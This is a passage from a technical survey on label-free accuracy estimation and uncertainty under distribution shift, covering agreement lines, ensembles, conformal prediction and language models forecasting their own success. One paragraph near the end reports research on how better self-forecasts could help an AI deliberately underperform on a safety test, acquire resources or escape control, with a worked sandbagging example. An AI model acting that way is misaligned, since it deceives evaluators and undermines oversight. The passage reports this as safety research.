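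Garg and colleagues prove that ATC estimates accuracy correctly in one simple case. Each input has a reliable feature and a misleading one. The misleading feature, such as a photograph's background, usually matches the label, and the shift changes how often it does. All the model's mistakes, and all the inputs below the threshold, are cases where the background contradicts the label. If such cases become twice as common, both the error rate and the share of inputs below the threshold double. The proof requires the reliable feature to keep the same distribution within each class. If its strongest values disappear from the target data, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

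### Accuracy and agreement on a line

The methods so far examine one model, or two copies of it. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, plotted many models' target accuracy against their source accuracy and found that the points often fall almost exactly on a straight line. The fit is better after a probit transform, Φ⁻¹, which converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). Anyone who knows the line can estimate a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy, but fitting the line requires target labels.

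Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to fit it without labels. They took pairs of neural networks and measured how often each pair agreed on the source and on the target. When the accuracies fell on a line, the agreement rates did too, and the two lines nearly coincided. This suggests a simple procedure:

1. Take at least three networks and measure the agreement of every pair on both datasets.
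2. Fit the line Φ⁻¹(target agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b.
3. Estimate each network's target accuracy as Φ(a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b).

For the shift from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, a is 0.857 and b is −0.205. A network with a source accuracy of 95% has a probit value of 1.645, which the line converts to 1.205, or an accuracy of 88.6%. The line fitted to true accuracies gives 87.9%. The two lines match less well for CIFAR-10.2, another remake of the dataset, where the same calculation gives 87.6% and the line fitted to true accuracies gives 83.6%.

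A refined version also uses each network's agreement with the others on the target data. The table compares this version's average error with those of two other methods.

| Target | R² of agreement line | Agreement line | ATC | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
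| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

The method's main advantage is that users can calculate R² without labels and distrust the estimate when the fit is poor. On the last two datasets, R² was low and the errors were indeed larger. But this check relies on a regularity observed in experiments, and like any check without target labels, it can't rule out a concept shift.

Checkpoints saved during a single training run can replace a large collection of networks. Estimates made with these checkpoints were off by an average of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2. For older kinds of model, such as random forests, the agreement line and the accuracy line did not match.

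### Foundation models

A foundation model is a large model that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to a task, often with little further training. Copies adapted from the same model may remain so similar that they agree too often for the line method to work.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (Saxena, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of making the copies differ: giving each one a different random final layer, a different order of training examples, or a different 10% of the training data. The table shows the average error relative to true performance, so an error of 10% means 5 percentage points when the true accuracy is 50%.

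| What differed between copies | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Questions on Amazon reviews | Questions on Reddit posts | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of examples | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Subset of examples | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

Only random final layers reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With the other two methods, the copies agreed nearly as often on the target as on the source, which hid much of the fall in accuracy.

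Saxena and colleagues also fine-tuned language models from different families, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, and found that they all fell on the same line, so a collection can include several families. With a mixed collection, the estimates had a relative error of under 4% on questions about Reddit posts, compared with 19% for ATC. ATC did better on ImageNet-V2, with an error of 3% compared with 8%. These comparisons left out shifts where the agreement rates fitted a line poorly.

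The method failed for pretrained models used without fine-tuning. That is a serious limitation today, since many people give a general-purpose model instructions instead of fine-tuning it.

### Misleading clues

When models' accuracies on new data are plotted against their accuracies on the original data, the points don't always follow a line. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 models on each of several image datasets in which a minority subpopulation typically made up 10% of the data. They tested the models on an equal mix of majority and minority. In one dataset, most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors, so a model could do well on the majority by recognising the setting.

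In datasets with such spurious correlations, minority accuracy followed a curve when plotted against majority accuracy, even after the probit transform. Along part of the curve, models with higher majority accuracy had lower minority accuracy. For instance, if majority accuracy rose from 80% to 95% while minority accuracy fell from 60% to 45%, source accuracy would rise from 78% to 90%, but accuracy on the equal mix would stay at 70%.

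Agreement between models exceeded accuracy in these datasets, so estimates based on it would be systematically too high. Models that rely on the same setting agree even when they are wrong, because they make the same mistakes. The agreement rates also followed a curve, so a poor linear fit may be a sign of this problem. When the minority was rare but there was no misleading clue, the probit transform straightened the curve and agreement matched accuracy almost perfectly.

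### Changes in predicted classes

A model can also become biased towards one class after a shift while remaining confident. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows why average confidence doesn't detect this. Average confidence in effect measures how far the model's probabilities are from the labels the model chose. Those are the closest possible labels, so no other set would imply a smaller error.

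Suppose half of a detector's training cases contain a target, such as a ship, and the rest contain only clutter, such as echoes from waves. In rough seas, the detector reports clutter in 90% of cases and a target in 10%, always with 95% confidence. Its average confidence implies an error rate of 5%. But if half of the cases still contain a target, at least 40% of the answers must be wrong.

Zang and colleagues instead match the model's probabilities to a set of labels with the same proportions as the training data, using the cheapest possible matching. The cost of a match is 1 minus the probability the model gave to that label. In the example, 40% of the cases have to take a "target" label despite the model's 95% confidence in clutter, so the estimated error is

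0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 41%

They tested this on radar recordings of the sea off Yantai, China. They trained eight detectors and evaluated each on 70 other recordings. The table gives errors in percentage points, averaged so that recordings with high error rates count as much as the more common ones with low error rates. The thresholded version counts the costs past a threshold instead of averaging them, as ATC does with confidence.

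| Method | Two classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Difference of confidences | 31.5 | 35.1 |
| ATC (negative entropy) | 27.1 | 31.4 |
| Matching to training proportions | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| Matching with a threshold | 2.2 | 6.2 |

The older methods were worst when the detectors had deteriorated most, which is when operators most need a warning. But the new method requires the true proportions of the classes to stay the same. If only 10% of the cases in the example actually contained a target, the detector might be right 95% of the time, and the estimated error would still be 41%. The method would also overestimate the pneumonia detector's error in January, because it would count the extra cases from an outbreak as false alarms. It is therefore a poor choice when a label shift is likely.

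### An upper bound on the error

When an overestimate of accuracy would be dangerous, an upper bound on the error may be more useful than a best guess. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, derive one by training a second model, called a critic, to agree with the deployed model on the source and disagree with it on the target, much as Detectron does. The disagreement discrepancy between the deployed model f and a critic g is

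Δ(f, g) = target disagreement rate − source disagreement rate

If a fixed rule y* determines the correct labels, a model's error rate is the rate at which it disagrees with y*. Therefore

target error = source error + Δ(f, y*)

The second term is unknown, so Rosenfeld and Garg replace it with the critic's discrepancy, Δ(f, g). The result is an upper bound if Δ(f, y*) ≤ Δ(f, g), meaning that the model's disagreement with the true rule rises no more from source to target than its disagreement with the critic does. Suppose the source error is 10%, and the critic disagrees with the model on 3% of fresh source inputs and 28% of fresh target inputs. The bound on the target error is then 10% + (28% − 3%) = 35%. With 10,000 inputs each from source and target, allowing for sampling error adds about 3 points if the bound is to hold with 95% probability.

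Unlike Detectron's alarm, the result is an upper bound on the error rate itself, but the bound can be loose. A critic that disagrees with the screening model on every older patient and no younger one has a discrepancy of 70% − 20% = 50 points, which gives a bound of 58% when the true error is 15.5%. Restricting the critic to simple functions of what the network has learned tightens the bound but makes the assumption more likely to be false. Concept shift can also break the assumption. If the labels change but the inputs don't, every critic has a discrepancy of zero and the bound stays at the source error.

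Rosenfeld and Garg found that the assumption held in almost all of their tests. On average, the bound was about as close to the true error as the leading estimates were.

### Recent comparisons

Most of the early tests used a few familiar image datasets. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison of ten methods, including ATC, difference of confidences and the agreement line, using 1,444 models and 29 target datasets. It measured how closely the ranking by each method's scores matched the ranking by true performance, which is an easier task than estimating accuracy itself. Most methods did well on artificial corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts, such as new camera locations, backgrounds or groups of people. Corruptions were also the most common test in earlier work, so errors in ordinary use are probably larger than the small ones published there.

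One response is to use knowledge from outside the model. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP, a foundation model that matches images with text. CLIP's raw scores are nearly equal for all classes, so the method first rescales them to resemble the deployed model's probabilities. It then averages the two models' probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model, and measures how closely the deployed model agrees with this average. A threshold set on source data converts the agreement into an error rate, as in ATC.

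The new method's average error was 6.5 points, compared with 6.7 for the best existing method, and it did best on only 6 of 18 datasets. With SigLIP, a similar foundation model, the error was 7.3 points. So far, using a second, independent model has hardly improved the estimates, though it seems a sensible way to catch shared mistakes.

*On the Evaluation of Capability Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 methods on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. The ten datasets covered tasks such as multiple-choice questions, sentiment and reading comprehension. Some methods used labelled sets of questions to learn how the model's average uncertainty relates to its performance. The table shows the methods' average errors when the labelled and unlabelled questions came from the same dataset.

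| Method | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Average confidence | 28.7 |
| Average confidence after temperature scaling | 19.2 |
| ATC | 4.4 |
| Performance on the labelled questions, reused unchanged | 3.5 |
| Linear regression on uncertainty | 3.4 |

Average confidence did especially badly on the three reading datasets, where confidence came from the likelihood of a whole written answer. Its error on the other seven datasets was still about 20 points. The best methods hardly beat reusing the known performance, which is unsurprising when there is no shift, because it is then already a good estimate.

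Hu and colleagues then took the labelled questions from one dataset and the unlabelled ones from another. The estimates' errors generally grew, though less when the datasets were similar. The best method's error was 3.6 points going from film reviews to product reviews, and 25 points going from everyday reasoning to judging summaries. The best method also varied between pairs of datasets, and a user without labels couldn't have known which one to choose.

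Better calibration would make average confidence useful again. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a way to calibrate a reasoning model's confidence without labels, based on agreement between its answers. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. When the questions changed to other languages, this error averaged 0.08 with the method, compared with 0.14 for the model's own token probabilities. Gaps in opposite directions cancel in the overall average, so average confidence would be off by at most about 8 points in those tests, instead of 14. One variant that relied on token probabilities did worse than the unadjusted probabilities when the type of mathematics problem changed.

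## Do a model's own uncertainty estimates survive a shift?

If a model is still calibrated on new data, its average confidence there matches its accuracy. Developers would therefore like a measure of confidence that falls when inputs become unfamiliar. Amodei and colleagues suggested in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that a very flexible neural network might be close enough to well specified that its only remaining error comes from learning from a limited sample. The bootstrap measures the effect of a limited sample, so it might predict how well such a network will do on new data.

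### Retraining on resampled data

The bootstrap imitates collecting the training data again:

1. Draw n examples at random from the n training examples, putting each one back after drawing it. Some examples appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all.
2. Train a new copy of the model on this sample.
3. Repeat many times, and compare the copies' predictions for a new input.

If the predictions vary a lot, they depend heavily on which examples happened to be in the training data. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the label itself, which more data of the same kind would not reduce. A common way to separate them uses entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome:

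epistemic uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of each copy's prediction

Suppose every copy of the model gives a patient a 50% chance of having a disease. The entropy of the average prediction and the average entropy of the individual predictions are both 1 bit, so the epistemic uncertainty, which is the difference between them, is zero. For another patient, half the copies give 5% and half give 95%. The average prediction is still 50%, but the average entropy of the individual predictions is only 0.29 bits, which leaves 0.71 bits of epistemic uncertainty.

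Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, prove that in large samples the bootstrap gives the same epistemic uncertainty as an exact Bayesian calculation. With two labels, it is approximately

Var(p̂) / (2p(1 − p))

where p is the true probability of one label and Var(p̂) is the variance of the model's estimate of it. This shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The proof assumes that the family is well specified and that the data determine every parameter, and Jain and Bates concede that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks.

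Amodei and colleagues also cautioned that the usual theory of the bootstrap doesn't allow for the local minima and flat regions in a network's training loss. They added that even the family of all computer programs may be misspecified in practice, because a limited sample is only enough to learn programs up to a certain length. Misspecification is also hard to detect.

### Copies that agree and are wrong

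Suppose a drug's effect equals the dose x up to a dose of 1 and stays at 1 for higher doses. The model is

y = ax + b × max(0, x − 1)

where b is the change in slope at a dose of 1. The family is well specified, because a = 1 and b = −1 give the true relation. The training data come from 1,000 patients with doses spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A doctor now wants to predict the effect of a dose of 2.

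The second term is zero for every training patient, so the data contain no information about b. If b starts at 0, it stays there during training, and every bootstrapped copy predicts an effect of about 2. The copies' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.01, but the true effect is 1, so the error is about 90 times the spread. With 100 times as many patients on the same doses, the spread would be ten times smaller, but the error would be just as large.

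The bootstrap fails here because there is no overlap, and resampling can't produce doses that nobody received. Starting each copy with a different random b can help. If the starting values have a standard deviation of 1, the predictions for a dose of 2 also vary by about 1, which is a useful warning, but with a standard deviation of 0.1 they vary by only about 0.1. Because there is no evidence about higher doses, the size of the warning depends on how the developers chose the starting values.

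Copies also can't reveal a change in p(y|x). In the earlier example about sleep, 75% of the source patients who slept badly were depressed. With 10,000 source patients, nearly all bootstrapped copies would estimate this share to be between 74% and 76%. If a label shift has happened, the true share at the new clinic is 96%, but the copies' estimates would stay the same because they come only from source data.

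Several trained copies of a model can agree on a wrong answer even where there are training data. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, trained several networks to fit a curve and to estimate the noise around it. In one region, regularisation kept the networks from fitting the true curve, but their predictions still agreed closely. Their noise estimates there were too high because they included the networks' own errors, although the data had almost no noise. The same problems appeared in a real regression dataset.

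*Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), a study of networks that approximate calculations in particle physics, found that a more flexible network significantly reduced this kind of bias, which an ensemble could not remove. This supports Amodei and colleagues' reliance on flexible models, at least for familiar inputs.

### Why ensembles replaced the bootstrap

Most developers now use deep ensembles instead of the bootstrap. They train several networks on all the data, each with different random starting values and a different order of examples, and average the predicted probabilities. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, preferred to use all the data because a bootstrapped network trains on only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks usually do better with more data.

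*Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?* (Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran, 2020) tested whether the bootstrap's weak results came from the training examples that resampling leaves out. Even with an adjustment for the number of distinct examples, bootstrapped ensembles did no better than simpler methods.

Jain and Bates used a smooth form of the bootstrap, which reweights the examples without dropping any. They trained several networks on each of many reweighted versions of the data. This let them divide the epistemic uncertainty into a part caused by resampling and a part caused by randomness in training.

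| Task | Model | Resampling part as a share of the training part |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Trained from scratch | 11% |
| ImageNet | Trained from scratch | 30% |
| News topics | Pretrained language model, fine-tuned | 37% |
| Skin lesions | New layers on a pretrained image network | 66% |

On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ensemble's estimate was 84% to 98% of the training part, so the bootstrap added little. Resampling mattered more in the two tasks with pretrained models. Copies of a pretrained model start with mostly the same parameters, so their training is less random. The skin dataset also had only 900 training images, which would make the choice of examples matter more.

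Jain and Bates conclude that training a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data. That may be good advice for familiar inputs, but in the drug example only data on higher doses would help. Averaging M networks also divides only the variance from training by M, and doesn't reduce the error from their shared dataset (*Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, 2022).

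The bootstrap has a further problem when examples are not independent. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) found that a bootstrapped ensemble was overconfident about the behaviour of atoms, probably because the training examples were snapshots from the same simulations, which made the resampled datasets too similar.

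### Confidence on corrupted data

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was an early large comparison of uncertainty methods under shift. It tested image classifiers on 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities. It also tested models that predict ad clicks, with a growing share of the category values replaced by random ones. The table shows the median calibration error over the corrupted datasets, in percentage points, followed by the upper quartile, which a quarter of the datasets exceeded.

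| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7 / 28.8 | 10.2 / 16.4 | 9.7 / 13.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 / 18.0 | 7.2 / 12.9 | 11.3 / 14.9 |
| Dropout during prediction | 3.4 / 17.4 | 4.3 / 10.9 | 8.5 / 11.6 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7 / 11.0 | 3.2 / 5.3 | 10.0 / 14.1 |

Dropout during prediction means leaving dropout on after training and averaging many predictions from one network. Every method got worse as the shift grew. Ensembles did best on heavily corrupted images, and five networks gave most of the benefit. But on advertisements, an ensemble was no better calibrated than a single network, and temperature scaling made calibration worse.

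Ovadia and colleagues also tested classifiers on DNA from a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar bacteria. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

It is unclear whether ensembles do well because their members disagree. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found that a single larger network could match an ensemble's uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data, and that disagreement between members did not contribute meaningfully. Ovadia and colleagues had found no such benefit from doubling a network's width, so size alone may not be enough. If Abe and colleagues are right, though, an ensemble's main advantage is that it is a more accurate model.

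Recent work still favours ensembles but shows that they are far from reliable. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), a deep ensemble did best on the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but its accuracy was only 58% and its calibration error was 21 points. BatchEnsemble uses fewer resources by having its members share most of their parameters, but those members hardly disagreed.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested a network that predicts how a robot's state will change. The original ensemble's members shared most of the network, and training them separately made the uncertainty estimates about twice as good. But 100 steps ahead, ranges that should have contained the true state 68% of the time contained it only 15% of the time. They would have needed to be about five times as wide.

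Developers rarely train every copy of a large pretrained model from scratch. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) trained three classifiers on top of one shared copy of the language model BERT, and this approach still did best overall among the text classification methods it compared. However, if the shared part misses a feature of the input, all three classifiers miss it too. A 2026 survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, lists calibration under shift as an open research problem.

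### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes a different approach and uses labelled examples to turn any model's predictions into ranges with a guaranteed success rate. Suppose a model predicts how many days patients take to recover, and the clinic wants ranges that contain the true number at least 90% of the time:

1. Take n labelled source cases that the model did not train on, called the calibration set. Give each one a score, such as the size of the model's error in days.
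2. Sort the scores and find the threshold q, the score in position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. With 999 cases, this is the 900th smallest.
3. For each new patient, give the range from q days below the prediction to q days above it.

If the new patient comes from the same distribution, their score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so it is at most q with probability at least 90%. This probability is called the coverage. The guarantee holds for any model, but a bad model gives wide ranges. For classification, the method gives a set of possible labels rather than a range.

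Suppose the model's errors are spread evenly between 0 and 5 days for younger patients and between 0 and 20 days for older ones. As in the screening example, 80% of the source patients are younger, and the threshold is about 10 days. This threshold covers every younger patient but only half of the older ones. At the clinic, where 70% of patients are older, coverage falls to 65%.

Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct this with importance weights. The new threshold is the smallest q for which

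total weight of cases with a score up to q ≥ 0.9 × (total weight of all cases + w(x))

where w(x) is the weight of the new input, whose score is still unknown. In the example, the threshold rises to about 17 days, which covers all of the younger patients and 86% of the older ones, or 90% overall. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, a shift towards easier inputs would lower the threshold instead. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a similar correction for label shift.

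A very unusual input can make the range unlimited. If the calibration cases have a total weight of 1,000, this happens when w(x) is above about 111, because no threshold then satisfies the inequality. An unlimited range is not very useful, but it shows that the data contain too little information about such inputs.

The guarantee requires the weights to be correct, and *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) calls this the key assumption. If the clinic thought only half of its patients were older, the threshold would be 16 days and coverage would be 86%. The guarantee also requires p(y|x) to stay the same. If the errors for the clinic's older patients ranged up to 30 days, correct weights would still give a threshold of 17 days, but coverage would be 70%.

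Coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets, so it can be lower with a particular set. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that weighting reduces the effective sample size, which makes coverage vary more between sets. With 1,000 calibration patients, the standard deviation of coverage is about 1 percentage point without a shift and 1.7 points after weighting for the clinic's patients.

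*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) guarantees coverage for the particular calibration set by aiming for a slightly higher level. Cruder guarantees depend on the largest weight and can be far too cautious. In one example, a tiny region has a weight of 21 and everything else has a weight of about 0.99. The effective sample size falls by only about a sixth, but a bound based on the largest weight is as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller.

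### Predicting when robots will fail

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how calibrated alarms behave on unfamiliar tasks. A vision-language-action model controls a robot using camera images and written instructions. The researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to compute a failure score from the model's internal activations at each step. An alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold.

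They compared three ways of setting the threshold, using 158 to 209 labelled attempts at familiar tasks:

- **Max-conformal** takes the highest score from each successful attempt and applies ordinary conformal prediction to these scores.
- **Functional conformal** is similar, but its threshold changes over the course of an attempt.
- **Learn-then-test** looks for a threshold that keeps false alarms below one target and the share of failures detected in time above another. Both must hold with 90% confidence. If no threshold passes, it gives none.

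A false alarm is an alarm during an attempt that succeeds. The table shows the share of the 14 simulated runs in which each method met its false-alarm target. The results for learn-then-test cover only the 7 to 10 runs in which it found a threshold.

| False-alarm target | Max-conformal: seen / unseen tasks | Functional conformal: seen / unseen | Learn-then-test: seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
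| 10% | 57% / 50% | 71% / 36% | No threshold |
| 20% | 57% / 21% | 79% / 21% | 100% / 71% |
| 30% | 57% / 0% | 71% / 7% | 100% / 86% |
| 40% | 64% / 0% | 64% / 0% | 100% / 60% |
| 50% | 71% / 0% | 50% / 0% | 100% / 40% |

Max-conformal succeeded in 57–71% of runs on seen tasks across all seven targets tested, but in at most 21% of runs on unseen tasks for targets of 15% or more.

Conformal prediction controls the false-alarm rate on average, so individual runs on seen tasks can land above or below the target even when the method is working. With a 20% target, max-conformal's false-alarm rate averaged 19% on seen tasks, as intended. Its calibration failed on unseen tasks, where the rate averaged 37%.

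Learn-then-test did better partly because it was more cautious. With a 20% target, it averaged 15.5% false alarms on unseen tasks and detected 37% of failures in time. Max-conformal did almost the same with a 10% target, averaging 15.6% false alarms and detecting 35% of failures. A user could get much of the benefit by choosing a stricter target, but wouldn't know beforehand how much stricter it should be. Learn-then-test also shows when the calibration data can't support the requested targets.

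These guarantees don't formally cover unseen tasks, and none of the methods reweights the calibration data. Reweighting couldn't have helped where the calibration data lacked an entire skill, such as stacking objects. The 14 runs are also weaker evidence than 14 independent runs would be, because some shared the same unseen tasks.

The probe's scores also became less informative, which a better threshold can't fix. Podolinsky and colleagues measured the share of failures the probe detected in time and averaged it over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. This average fell from 68% on seen tasks to 39% on tasks that required a new skill.

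Users also need to know how often an alarm is right. If a share π of attempts fail, a false-alarm rate of at most α and a detection rate of at least β guarantee that the chance of failure after an alarm is at least

πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

About 58% of attempts failed in these simulations, so with α = 20% and β = 35%, at least 71% of alarms should be right. For a robot that fails in only 5% of attempts, the same α and β would guarantee only that at least 8% of alarms are right.

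## Can language models say in advance how well they will do?

The probe that predicted robots' failures used the model's internal activations. A simpler option with a language model is to ask it how likely it is to succeed. In-advance confidence is the estimate a model makes, before attempting a task, of its chance of success. Users can get this estimate without labels, before they pay for a long attempt or risk a serious failure.

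### Eliciting and scoring a forecast

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models could predict their own success on 1,140 Python programming tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. The researchers showed a model each task, told it not to solve the problem, and asked for the probability that it would solve it correctly in a single attempt. They warned it that if it predicted success and then failed, "it will lead to a very costly mistake". In a separate run, the model attempted the task, and automatic tests checked its code. Many recent models reason in hidden text before they answer, and could solve the task there before giving a forecast. The researchers switched this reasoning off to prevent that, which makes the test less like ordinary use.

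Suppose a model makes forecasts for 200 tasks, half of which it can solve:

| | Forecast of 95% | Forecast of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks it can solve | 80 | 20 |
| Tasks it can't solve | 40 | 60 |

Overconfidence is the average forecast minus the actual success rate, here 89% − 50% = 39 percentage points. AUROC measures how well the forecasts rank solvable tasks above unsolvable ones. If we pick one task of each kind at random, the solvable one has the higher forecast 48% of the time and the two tie 44% of the time. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.48 + 0.44/2 = 0.70. The model is badly overconfident, but its forecasts still help distinguish solvable tasks from unsolvable ones.

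Most tests of how well language models forecast their own success use a single set of tasks. They show how good the forecasts are on those tasks, but not whether the forecasts get worse when the mix of tasks changes. Such a change is a covariate shift if we treat the task as the input x and success or failure as the label y. Measuring its effect requires comparing forecasts on at least two different sets of tasks.

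Barkan and colleagues tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families on BigCodeBench. Every model was overconfident, and most had an AUROC above 0.5. Overconfidence fell steadily from the weakest Claude model to the strongest, and AUROC tended to rise, but most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. The other two families showed no such trend.

### Choosing which jobs to take

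Barkan and colleagues then offered a model nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for correct code and costing $1 for incorrect code. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result. It could see all of this when considering later contracts. The tasks came from a pool of 271 that every original model had solved and 193 that every one had failed. The 512 sequences covered every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks.

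Half of the contracts were solvable, so the expected profit per contract is

½ × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

A perfect forecaster would make $0.50 per contract, and a model that accepted every contract or none would make zero. If the model in the table above took any contract with a forecast over 50%, it would accept them all. If it took only those with forecasts of at least 90%, it would accept 80% of the solvable contracts and 40% of the unsolvable ones, and make $0.20 per contract, even though its ranking of the tasks would be no better than before.

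The more successful models improved in roughly this way. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose although its AUROC did not. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as it had at the start, and its profits stayed near zero. Even after failing repeatedly and being instructed to treat the failures as signs of overconfidence, all the models forecast success more than half of the time.

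The models' decisions mostly agreed with their forecasts. Each model tended to accept a contract when its stated probability was above some threshold, and the thresholds implied risk aversion. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the bad decisions came mainly from forecasts that were too high. The agreement also suggests that the stated probabilities are meaningful, although it can't prove that they reflect what drives the decisions.

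Better forecasts could also make a dangerous model more capable. *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (2025), an earlier post by the same researchers, models how better forecasts would help an AI to acquire resources, escape control or deliberately do badly on a safety test. Suppose a model is trying to score exactly 50 on a test of 100 questions. It can answer 60 correctly but forecasts 90. It would try to answer about 56 questions correctly and deliberately get the rest wrong, so it would score only about 33, which an evaluator might notice is low.

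### Forecasts during and after the work

A model's forecast might improve after it starts a task, because it has seen more of the problem. Barkan and colleagues tested this on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix reported bugs in real software. They let each of ten models make up to 70 tool calls per task, such as running a command, and asked for a new forecast after each call.

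All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their AUROC rose at first, because their confidence increased quickly on tasks they went on to solve. It later fell below its starting value, as their confidence slowly rose on tasks they would fail too. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident. The models with hidden reasoning turned on did no better than the others.

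In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one agent forecast whether another agent built on the same model would succeed at 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. Before the work, the forecaster could read the software but not run anything. During the work it saw the attempt so far, and afterwards it saw the finished patch, the proposed change to the code. In a final condition, they told it to look for bugs in the patch before forecasting.

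| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast, a quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Average forecast, three quarters through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Average forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

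The forecasts made after the work were 34 to 55 points too high. They also ranked the tasks slightly less well than forecasts made before the work, when the agent knew less. This difference in ranking could be due to chance, since there were only 100 tasks and the 95% interval for GPT's AUROC before the work runs from 0.50 to 0.75. But all three models ranked the tasks less well after the work, and Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the agent too easily. On one task, adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the agent's first forecast was 45% because it was unsure of a name the code would need. It raised the forecast to 82% after seeing a tidy-looking patch, but the patch failed.

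Confidence usually fell during the work, an effect Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". Claude's average forecast dropped from 58% to 17%, below its actual success rate. But the forecast fell more on tasks Claude solved (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points), so the drop did not predict failure. The Sonnet models in the earlier study had become more confident as they worked. This may be because they judged their own work as they went along, while Kaddour and colleagues told a separate agent to look for signs of confusion.

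Agreement between the models was not a useful guide to accuracy either. Before the work, all three forecasts fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, but the shared prediction was right for only 13% of those. Using agreement to estimate accuracy, as some methods for image classifiers do, would have produced a large overestimate.

### Why recalibration can't fix the ranking

A developer who knows the outcomes of some past tasks can correct forecasts that are too high on average. Platt scaling, a standard method, replaces each forecast p with

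1 / (1 + exp(−(a × log(p/(1 − p)) + b)))

and chooses a and b to fit the known outcomes. For GPT's forecasts after the work, this reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. Telling the agent to look for bugs reduced it only to 0.30.

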